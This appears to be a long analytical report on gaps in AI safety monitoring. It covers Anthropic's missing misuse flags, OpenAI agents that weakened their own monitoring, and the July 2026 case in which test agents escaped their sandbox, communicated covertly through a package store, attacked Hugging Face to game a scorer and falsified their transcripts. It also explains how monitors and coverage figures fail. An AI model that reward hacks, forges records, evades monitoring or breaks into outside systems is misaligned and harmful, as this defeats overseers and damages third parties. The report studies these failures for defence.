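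The amount of misuse the scan could have missed depends on its sensitivity, which neither press account gives. If the scan catches 80% of real misuse, the chance of it missing two harmful conversations outside the red-teaming exercises is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so a clean result would make more than one such conversation unlikely. If it catches only 30%, the chance of it missing eight is still about 6%. Both calculations assume that the scan misses each conversation independently. That assumption would fail if one careful person disguised every request, and that person could have held hundreds of conversations without being flagged.

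If Anthropic knows which of its own red-teaming exercises involved biological weapons, it could estimate the scan's sensitivity from the share of them that the scan flagged. The estimate would be rough, because a real attacker might phrase requests differently from a paid tester.

The scan may also have missed dangerous answers to innocent-looking questions, because The Next Web's description suggests that it read only the messages people sent.

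Anthropic reassures readers partly by pointing out that most of the conversations were short. But one person could have spread a project over many of them, and a scan that judges each transcript separately would not connect them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees that long use of a model probably adds more risk than a single conversation, but argues that one conversation could matter a great deal if it supplied the only thing an attacker lacked.

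The flag rate is also uncertain, because the published numbers use different units. The 133 million figure counts exchanges, although *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* calls them conversations. The scan flagged transcripts, each of which may contain several exchanges. Dividing the 440 flagged transcripts from outside Anthropic's own teams by 133 million gives about 3 per million. If transcripts averaged five exchanges, there were about 27 million transcripts and the rate was about 17 per million. Neither rate can be compared with flag rates on Anthropic's other traffic, because the usual classifiers did not produce these flags.

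Outside reviewers do not appear to have checked any of these numbers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of the report for the research organisation METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review, though it made no redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the whole report but had not done so when the report came out.

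### How the gaps compare

In a smaller case from the same Anthropic report, the company's monitoring should have recorded what a set of AI agents did, but it did not cover the employee who had started them. Mowshowitz recounts that the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with access to very sensitive resources, and that the task involved starting more agents. Neither his account nor the blog commentary gives how long they ran. Staff found out when an agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident, and they shut it down. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the company could not determine exactly what the agent had intended because the logs were missing.

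A monitored system can also cause a gap in the records itself. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC News story carried by The Pulse of NH.

OpenAI's audit events stopped after months or years of normal logging, so an alert for falling volume could have caught the loss. The same alert would not have worked for Anthropic's contractor traffic, because the gap began when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards and the number of flags had always been zero. Comparing the number of exchanges with the number of classifier scores would have revealed the gap, as would a planted test message if it carried the same marker as the contractors' traffic.

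The two companies also lost different kinds of information. Anthropic could make up for its missing flags by scanning the stored transcripts, but later analysis cannot recover the name of the person who created an API key. Organisations with limited storage should therefore back up facts like this before scores that they can recalculate.

As far as the published accounts show, none of these gaps was found by an alarm designed to detect it. Customers noticed OpenAI's gap, and accidental damage revealed the unmonitored agents. Anthropic's report describes two similar cases involving controls other than logs. Filters meant to keep certain research transcripts out of its training data were misconfigured for several generations of models, and the company found out only while investigating a recent model's behaviour. In another project, several agents quietly stopped doing part of their assigned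 research and wrote their reasons in a shared notebook. The automated scores stayed normal, and nobody opened the notebook for three days.

The published cases are largely those in which the alarms had already failed, so they are not evidence that alarms rarely work. When an alarm works, an engineer may restore the missing setting within ten minutes, and few companies would publish a report about that.

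### What published failures leave out

Case reports are good evidence of how a gap can happen. One documented example is enough to show that a missing setting can silently remove months of audit events, or that one switch can disable both a safeguard and its log. Engineers elsewhere can then check their own systems for the same faults, which Anthropic gives as one of its reasons for disclosing them.

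We cannot tell from the reports how common such gaps are, because a gap becomes public only if someone discovers it and the organisation decides to publish it. If organisations discovered a tenth of their gaps and published a tenth of those, two published cases would correspond to about 200 gaps.

Missing records are more likely to be discovered when people outside the organisation use them. OpenAI's customers had their own reasons to read the audit log, so thousands of people outside the company could have noticed the missing entries. But nobody outside Anthropic reads its classifier flags. Published cases therefore probably under-represent gaps in records that only the organisation uses, and most safety monitoring produces such records.

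Published cases also give a poor idea of how long gaps last. Suppose that many gaps began exactly a year ago and that each had a 10% chance of discovery every month. The average gap would last ten months, but 28% would still be open and unknown today, and those already discovered would have lasted only about five months on average. Other missing cases can make gaps seem longer than they are. If an engineer replaces the faulty service after a week and closes the gap by accident, no one may ever notice it.

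Companies that search harder for failures find more of them and may look worse for it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic carried out a large review only after events at OpenAI prompted it, and that the review found three incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into real websites during tests. US Rep. Casar's office later wrote to Anthropic to ask what period and which models the 141,006 reviewed runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that there had been no other incidents. A review can support such a statement only for the runs it covered and the incidents its methods would have recognised.

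Searches of this kind take substantial resources. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that selected 9.2 million transcripts for closer examination, yet an incident from January became known only in August. According to the article, companies are legally required to report incidents only once they know about them. A company that never searches may therefore have nothing to report, and its lack of reports is not evidence that its monitoring works better than Anthropic's.

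Developers may not publish every failure they know about. Anthropic withheld one incident from its report entirely. It had asked an instance of its model Mythos 5 to review the report's section on misalignment, and the instance judged that incident to be among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave and argued that the company could have published a less specific version.

Measuring how often gaps occur would require testing randomly chosen systems, whether or not anyone suspected a fault. For example, an auditor could list every route by which a company's traffic reaches its models, pick 60 at random and send a test event through each. If all 60 events produced the expected record, the auditor could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of routes were broken. The list would have to come from a source other than the monitoring system,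 such as billing or network records.

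## Reconstructing the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion from logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident left an enormous number of records, unlike the cases of missing audit events and classifier flags. Three groups have reconstructed it from different sets of these records, so readers can check each account against the others.

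OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since 198 have never been solved by any model. Agents with hopeless tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet, but all of them could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. They used it to exchange messages and then to get onto the internet. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face to look for information about the test. They entered its production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

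### Three accounts of the same days

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still did not know whose model had attacked it. It published a fuller timeline on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server they had taken over as a base, then matched them to its own platform's logs.

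On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report based on records from its research systems and on transcripts of training and test runs. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

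| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Agents' logs from the outside server, matched to platform logs | Logs of its research systems, and transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the main message board |
| Period | 9 to 13 July | 20 April to 20 July, with a few later steps | 26 June to 13 July, but almost entirely from 7 July |
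| Scope | How the intruders got in and what they reached | Technical events, causes and planned fixes | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |

The accounts agree closely on the main events. OpenAI dates the first leak of data from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on 11 July and the first command that an agent ran there to 16:07. Wijk and colleagues put these at about 04:40 and 16:00, but they relied on the two companies for some technical details, so the accounts are not fully independent.

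The accounts also conflict on smaller details. OpenAI says an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. The accounts also differ on when agents first had full control of the outside server. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives 04:01 on 9 July, from Hugging Face's timeline, but OpenAI's first confirmed case is at 11:34. Each company can give only the earliest case in its own records, so agents may have had control sooner. The earlier time seems more likely, because OpenAI's own list of events has agents sharing a way into that server at 03:32.

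The count of 17,600 actions is also easy to misread. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 4,914 of them, or 28%, date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The count includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, and the summary gives no total for comparison.

A larger disagreement concerns motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's explanation is similar. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Hugging Face had the agents' commands, whereas the outside investigators could also read their reasoning. Their AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents'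 attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or attempts for about 30%. Nobody had time to check these tags carefully, and the two motives overlap, so it is probably safest to say most agents wanted both.

### How much of the activity the investigators had

When Wijk and colleagues first visited at the end of July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then roughly 200 more. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set, but OpenAI preferred to use the existing transcripts and have the investigators state the data's limits.

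They measured those limits on their second visit. They drew 100 random messages from the message board, identified 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They found the agent for only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some authors the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

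OpenAI then invited the investigators back a third time and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. These came from a simple search for test runs that mentioned the message board, so the selection no longer depended on what OpenAI already knew about the attack. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93. For six more they found the likely author but not the action, and one remained unexplained. They concluded that agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it.

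Both figures have some sampling error because they come from a sample of 100. Finding 93 actions is compatible with a true share between about 86% and 97%. One unexplained message in 100 supports a share of at least about 95% for the authors, which is not quite enough to establish "well over".

The missing data had affected the findings. After the second visit, the investigators still could not tell how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. They did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Additional transcripts and a new search for tampering both contributed to that discovery.

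The 90% figure measures completeness only for agents that used one message board. The sampled messages came from that board, and OpenAI found nearly all the transcripts by searching for its name. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both the sample and the transcripts. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through Artifactory. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not examine it closely. They also saw agents exchanging files through outside services, and believe this was a small minority of the traffic.

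Some activity may be missing from the transcripts because of what the agents were doing. The agents' containers sometimes reset, and each reset wiped an agent's recent activity from its transcript. Agents tried to cause resets on purpose, and at least one considered doing so to remove evidence of cheating. The investigators saw no successful attempt, but found weak signs that some resets were a side effect of experiments in tampering. If so, these gaps are not random, and the transcripts under-record tampering. Many transcripts, including those of the most important coordinators, also stop at about 01:30 on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why.

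The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. The investigators found unsuccessful attempts by agents to delete or edit messages before 14 July, and no successful ones, but had no transcripts from the following week.

### Falsified transcripts

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task. Many therefore worked on ways to make a transcript show a command and result that differed from what had really happened. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed the word "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

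The 7% figure is probably too low, because it comes from an automated search by GPT-5.6 Sol that missed several cases the investigators knew about from other evidence. A more careful forgery would also be harder to spot. However, the agents had to set up each forgery through actions that the transcript did record, and if any agent had managed a large forgery, the investigators would have expected to find some moderately ambitious ones too.

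OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Yet Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, which they took to be authoritative. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI means only that no agent changed an entry after the system had written it. The investigators found no such later edits either. The forgeries they did find were already in the entries when the system wrote them, so a tamper-evident log would have preserved them.

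Zhao's remedy is a second record that the agent does not write, which can expose some forgeries. Hugging Face's platform logs were such a record. If an agent's transcript showed a harmless command while its real command reached a Hugging Face server, the server's log could still contain the request.

### Estimated times and AI analysts

The transcripts came with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated the action times from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example in a reply from a web server. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours out. The test over-represents stretches of transcript with many known times.

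These timestamps are accurate enough for an hourly chart of the attack but often too rough to establish which agent did something first. For instance, three agents seem to have falsified output before the agent whose method spread across the board, but the investigators accept that faulty timestamps could explain this apparent order.

The investigators also had far too much text to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. They report that the agents were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data when making a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check thoroughly.

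Some of the errors may be biased in one direction. In one case, an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst failed to say plainly that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound worse than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them on purpose, although they noticed no instance of this.

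Hugging Face also used AI to read its logs. Its staff first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack data, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Neither group could have covered so many records so quickly by hand.

Numbers that depend on an AI's judgement can change a lot with the wording of the question. Under strict criteria, at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while looser criteria gave about 50%. The message count also depends on the method. Counting entries on the board gives over 70,000 messages and files, but a second database, built from what the transcripts show agents writing and reading, has about 110,000. The investigators think the second figure is too high, mainly because it includes messages that agents tried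 and failed to post.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several earlier signs that its agents were breaking out of their test environment.

| Date | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to do both in June |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
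| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, closed some routes and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity by internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The 27 June alert came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, and the 5 July alert came more than five days before. The alert that led to a full response came eight days after they entered and six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. It concerned the agents breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems, rather than the Hugging Face intrusion.

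Responders had the relevant data on 27 June and understood much of what it showed, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. Slow records therefore had little to do with the delay. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Even a complete, accurate and prompt alert can be useless if the person who reads it treats it as a quirk of one test.

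Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI conceded some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Sabin (2026) writes more bluntly in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two employees had also emailed executives about inadequate monitoring during tests. According to the Times, which saw messages, the executives replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible.

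The important alerts are easy to pick out in hindsight. The decision of 27 June is hard to judge because OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff investigated and rightly dismissed in those weeks. Restarting the same kind of test two days after the 5 July finding is harder to excuse, because agents often cheat on tests but rarely take administrator control of a company's internal systems.

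Connecting the two companies' records took even longer. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, while OpenAI had transcripts of the agents attacking Hugging Face. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. This match between separately held records is the best evidence that both companies were investigating the same event.

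### Whether the new monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. It claims the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The timing makes the claim plausible. The agents reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first got data out of a Hugging Face server. A monitor could have missed the first two days and still given a day's warning. The agents' reasoning was also unusually open. One agent noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues found agents that wanted to disguise their actions from the scorer, but none that tried to disguise their reasoning for that purpose.

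But OpenAI gives no figures for this claim. It developed the expanded monitoring after the incident, and says that hindsight improved its ability to recognise such behaviour in past runs. Success on that incident is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one, especially if future models write down less of their reasoning. False alarms also matter, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and a monitor that alerted staff to every attempt to cheat might have made the serious cases hard to find.

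An alert would also have had to lead to a different decision from the one made on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That change may matter more than the monitor. OpenAI could better test the claim by running the monitor on older test runs that were not used to design it, and publishing what it caught and how often it would have alerted staff unnecessarily.

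### Which conclusions hold up

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The platform logs, OpenAI's logs and the agents' own reasoning all support this, so a few falsified test commands and missing records for a tenth of the activity could not overturn it. The scale of the cooperation is nearly as certain. The investigators count about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The second number came from an AI classifier and could be off by a fair amount, though missing transcripts would tend to make it too low. The dates of the early warnings are credible because OpenAI had little to gain from inventing them.

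Findings that something did not happen are much weaker. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. The attempts they found to deceive people, rather than automated checks, were rare and mild. Suppose a single agent had carried out a serious deception. If the transcripts hold 90% of the activity and the search catches half of such cases, the chance of finding it is 45% (0.9 × 0.5). The results show that such behaviour was uncommon, but the investigators acknowledge that they cannot rule out a few bad cases.

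Hugging Face's statement that the intruders accessed only five customer datasets is also a negative finding. It has better support, because the company's own logs cover its systems whether or not the agents' logs survived. Some doubt remains because Hugging Face decoded most, but not all, of the material the agents had encrypted.

### The effect of OpenAI's terms

OpenAI set the period that the outside investigation would cover and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to answer. Those terms excluded the events of May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the quality of its safeguards, and how it had investigated and responded. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within the period, but the questions did not cover how OpenAI handled them. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and otherwise had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were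 missing no critical steps from that earlier period.

As a result, outsiders have checked what the agents did far more thoroughly than what the company did. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from its models or its employees. The report does not explain, for example, why on-call staff thought the test could continue on 27 June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

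OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report apart from the general terms of their work. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private version had more than a hundred. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, but acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside researchers influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

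At least one redaction prevents readers from checking an estimate of how much data was lost. The investigators calculated that container resets had erased the records of 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the message board. They believe this overstates the lost activity and put the loss at 3% to 4%, but OpenAI removed their reasons as confidential. The lower figure is consistent with the result of tracing 100 messages, and even a loss of 7.5% would not change the main findings.

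## What developers, inspectors and practitioners report about coverage

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that its developers and users did not intend. In July, the monitor missed hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test, because it mostly did not cover that kind of work.

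Outsiders can rarely measure coverage themselves, so they depend on what developers publish, what the few inspectors developers give access to report, and what practitioners tell researchers.

### OpenAI's 99.9% figure

OpenAI produced the figure by counting its own traffic. In March, its monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read everything a coding agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and written reasoning. The system sent the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. Less than 0.1% of the traffic was unmonitored, and this came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

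In its August report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring had historically focused on internal coding use rather than research workloads, which include training runs and tests. This can be consistent with the coverage rate, because the test runs were not coding traffic and so were left out of both the monitored count and the total.

A coverage figure can depend heavily on its denominator, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 600,000 coding tasks and 400,000 research tasks in a month. The developer monitors 99.9% of the coding tasks and none of the research tasks. A coding task takes 50 actions on average and a research task takes 500.

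| What the developer counts | Total | Monitored | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 600,000 | 599,400 | 99.9% |
| All tasks | 1,000,000 | 599,400 | 59.9% |
| All actions | 230 million | about 30 million | 13% |

OpenAI gave only the first kind of figure. Its actual coverage of research in the spring may have been above zero, since the August report describes a focus on coding but doesn't rule out other monitoring.

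Even within coding, the unread 0.1% of traffic could matter more than its size suggests. If it came from agents in unusual set-ups that caused problems 100 times as often as the rest, it would produce about 9% of the problems. A monitor could also read the other 99.9% and still miss 20% of the problems in it.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, which now covers all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with internal use of its coding agent, Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a network misconfiguration. The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is only one success, but it involved the kind of workload that OpenAI had previously monitored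 less closely.

The denominator of a coverage figure can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that workloads launched by OpenAI's agents could fall outside the company's monitoring, and that OpenAI plans to require a safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload. A coverage figure based on a list of known workloads would leave out any that an agent started after the list was made. It would be safer to take the denominator from the servers that run the models, because they process every request whether or not anyone has registered the workload. The developer could then compare the amount of text those servers handled with the amount the monitor read.

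### Employee reports as a check on the monitor

OpenAI also supported its March figure with evidence that its monitor had flagged everything employees independently reported, as well as problems they had not reported.

This is a capture-recapture comparison in which the second list, the employee reports, contains no problems that the monitor missed. The standard formula would therefore give an estimate of zero missed problems. Allowing for dependence between the lists would not change the estimate, because the adjustment multiplies the number of employee reports that the monitor missed, which is zero.

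The strength of the result depends partly on the number of reports. If employees made 30 reports and the monitor caught every problem in them, it could still miss up to about 10% of the problems that employees notice, by the rule of three. A larger difficulty is that employees notice only some kinds of problem. Suppose there were 200 problems, 100 of them obvious and 100 well hidden. The monitor catches all the obvious ones and 20 of the hidden ones, while employees report 30 obvious ones and no hidden ones. The monitor has then caught every problem the employees reported but missed 80 of the 200, or 40%.

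The comparison also works only if the two sources are independent. If engineers had adjusted the monitor to catch behaviour that employees had already reported, its success on those reports would prove little.

In March, OpenAI's monitoring staff expected that a model planning to evade the monitor would reveal the plan in its reasoning, because models had so little control over what they wrote there. That argument was reasonable then but is weaker now, because newer models have far more control over their reasoning. Planting known violations, including well-hidden ones, would be a better check. The August plan includes automated tests of whether OpenAI's controls are working but gives no results.

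Employee reports are more useful for finding work that no monitor covers. For example, when an OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board in late May, the agents were running in research workloads, which had received less automated monitoring. After a report like that, someone should check whether the monitor was running on the workload at all. If it wasn't, the problem is a gap in coverage, and listing it among the monitor's missed detections would hide the cause.

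### METR's inspection of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the most extensive outside inspection so far, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR also ran its own tests and drew on published sources. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to veto.

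METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the company's efforts to find it and shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also concludes that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

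The evidence behind that finding is uneven. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, testing the software that monitors its agents. For the other three companies, METR relied more on what they told it about their monitoring. METR collected incidents from public reports, private reports by the companies and its own tests, so an incident that a company's monitoring missed would probably be missing from the collection too.

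An inspector who learns about coverage by asking the company can miss gaps that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic's classifier gap was open throughout METR's assessment period. METR was studying misbehaviour by internal agents, so it had no particular reason to look at the contractors' traffic. But if a similar fault had switched off the monitoring of internal agents, METR would not have found it by asking staff who did not know about it.

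The terms of the exercise also limit what readers can learn from the report. A company could withdraw without METR disclosing that it had taken part, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. Companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR noted a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to the conclusions about risk. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the report probably won't show which of the four has the widest coverage.

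These pressures mostly favour the companies, which makes METR's criticisms more credible than its reassurances. METR had reasons to be gentle about monitoring and still concluded that the systems could be fooled. Its reassurance that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust will also go out of date quickly. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and the period it studied ended five weeks before OpenAI's agents first wrote an unauthorised file to the company's package store.

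### What practitioners told NIST

METR studied four of the richest AI companies in the world. For a wider range of organisations, the best source is probably Rao and colleagues' work for NIST. They collected the views of people who build, buy, run and study AI systems at three online workshops in April and May 2025. The attendees were 33 federal experts, 26 invited outside experts and 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium, or 216 in all, although the report also gives a total of over 250. The organisers took notes instead of recording the sessions, so the quotations are near-verbatim. Two reviewers sorted the statements by subject, along with excerpts from 87 papers. The team had started with 23 papers and found the rest through citations, searches and attendees' suggestions.

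Attendees said that logs were scattered across many machines and hard to put back together. Messages also take time to travel between machines, so no one can record the state of every agent at the same instant, according to a paper that Rao and colleagues cite. The document company would have this problem if its agent ran on a customer's laptop, its model on a provider's servers and its classifier somewhere else.

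They also lacked reliable ground truth to check an AI system's output against. Asking users is a poor substitute. One attendee expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. If so, a company relying on these surveys could count complaints but not the satisfied users who closed the window.

Organisations that bought AI applications also could not see what the supplier did with their data. Model developers, in turn, may not know how customers use a model unless the customers monitor that use and share what they find. Even a willing company can find sharing difficult, because its logs may contain personal data that it cannot legally pass on without consent. Some employees use AI through personal accounts or devices, and an employer that cannot see this use cannot include it in the denominator when calculating coverage.

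One attendee considered it extremely important to record the uncertainty in monitoring results and complained that organisations ignore it. If the document company's dashboard shows that 0.4% of sessions have a flag, a manager needs to know whether the plausible range is 0.3% to 0.5% or 0.4% to 60%. Once the analyst who calculated the figure changes jobs, nobody may be able to reconstruct that range.

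Attendees also named the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is easy to get. The document company can record crashes and response times automatically, but it needs someone who knows what the customer wanted to keep to recognise a wrongful deletion. It could easily end up with excellent crash records and almost no information about lost contracts. Goodhart's law, which attendees also mentioned, makes this worse. It holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If managers reward a low count of flagged deletions, a team can meet the target by making the detector less sensitive.

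Rao and colleagues documented views and did not measure how common any of these problems are. The organisers asked attendees to name gaps and barriers, so even people whose monitoring mostly worked would have named some. In the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 said they ran or distributed AI products, though people could choose more than one role. How people interact with AI came up proportionally more often in the workshops than in the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that research may have neglected this subject, but the difference could also reflect who attended.

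The workshops also took place more than 18 months ago, and companies now give agents much longer and more complicated tasks, so fragmented logs have probably become a bigger problem. To find out how common the problem is, researchers would need to choose organisations at random and ask each to produce, for example, the complete traces of 50 randomly selected tasks from the previous month.

### How much to record

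One answer to all these gaps is to record everything and keep it, mainly because nobody knows in advance which records will matter. After the July incident, OpenAI searched millions of past training and test runs for behaviour that it had not been looking for at the time. It also replayed the recorded attack through its expanded monitoring. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Both the search and the replay required the old records. Anthropic likewise needed stored transcripts to search for misuse by its contractors.

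One reason to collect less data is that people discuss their health, employers and families with AI systems. Removing names does not always protect them because, as Rao and colleagues point out, the times and details of an agent's activities may be enough to identify its user. A complete archive is also a security risk, since an intruder who reaches it gets every conversation and any passwords that agents handled.

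The cost of monitoring includes storage and the people or models that read the records. Attendees at the NIST workshops warned that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of the cost. On this view, it is better for a company to run modest monitoring it can afford than to start comprehensive monitoring and abandon it.

Companies that cut logging to save money can disable detectors without noticing. Help Net Security's *A hollowed out data layer is making CISOs fly blind*, an opinion piece for chief information security officers, argues that security teams have cut log sources without knowing which alerts depended on them. It cites simulated attacks by the company Picus Security, in which gaps in log collection caused half the failures of detection rules. The piece reads like a pitch for software that would solve the problem, so its figures deserve some caution. Its basic advice, that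 a company should list the detectors that use a field before dropping it, needs no special product. If the document company stopped storing the names of deleted files, for instance, a detector that compared them with the customer's request would no longer work.

A company that decides to record less can keep a sample, keep summaries, or delete records after a fixed time.

### Sampling

If the document company keeps full traces for a random 1% of sessions, it can still estimate how often common problems occur, and it stores far less personal data. But when a customer asks what happened to a missing contract, there is a 99% chance that the company has no full trace of that session.

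A 1% random sample of sessions also misses most rare events. If five sessions in a month involve something dangerous, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 5%. Connections between sessions are even harder to preserve. If someone splits a harmful project across two sessions, the chance that the sample includes both is one in 10,000.

The company could instead choose 1% of its customers at random and keep all their sessions. Analysts could then connect the sessions within each chosen account and study how problems develop over time. They still could not investigate a complaint from anyone in the other 99%, or follow a scheme that spans several accounts.

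### Aggregation and Anthropic's Clio

Aggregation lets analysts see patterns across a large number of conversations without reading any of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in roughly this way:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
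2. Software groups conversations whose answers have similar meanings, and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. Claude writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group.
4. A model checks the summaries and removes any group that still contains private information.

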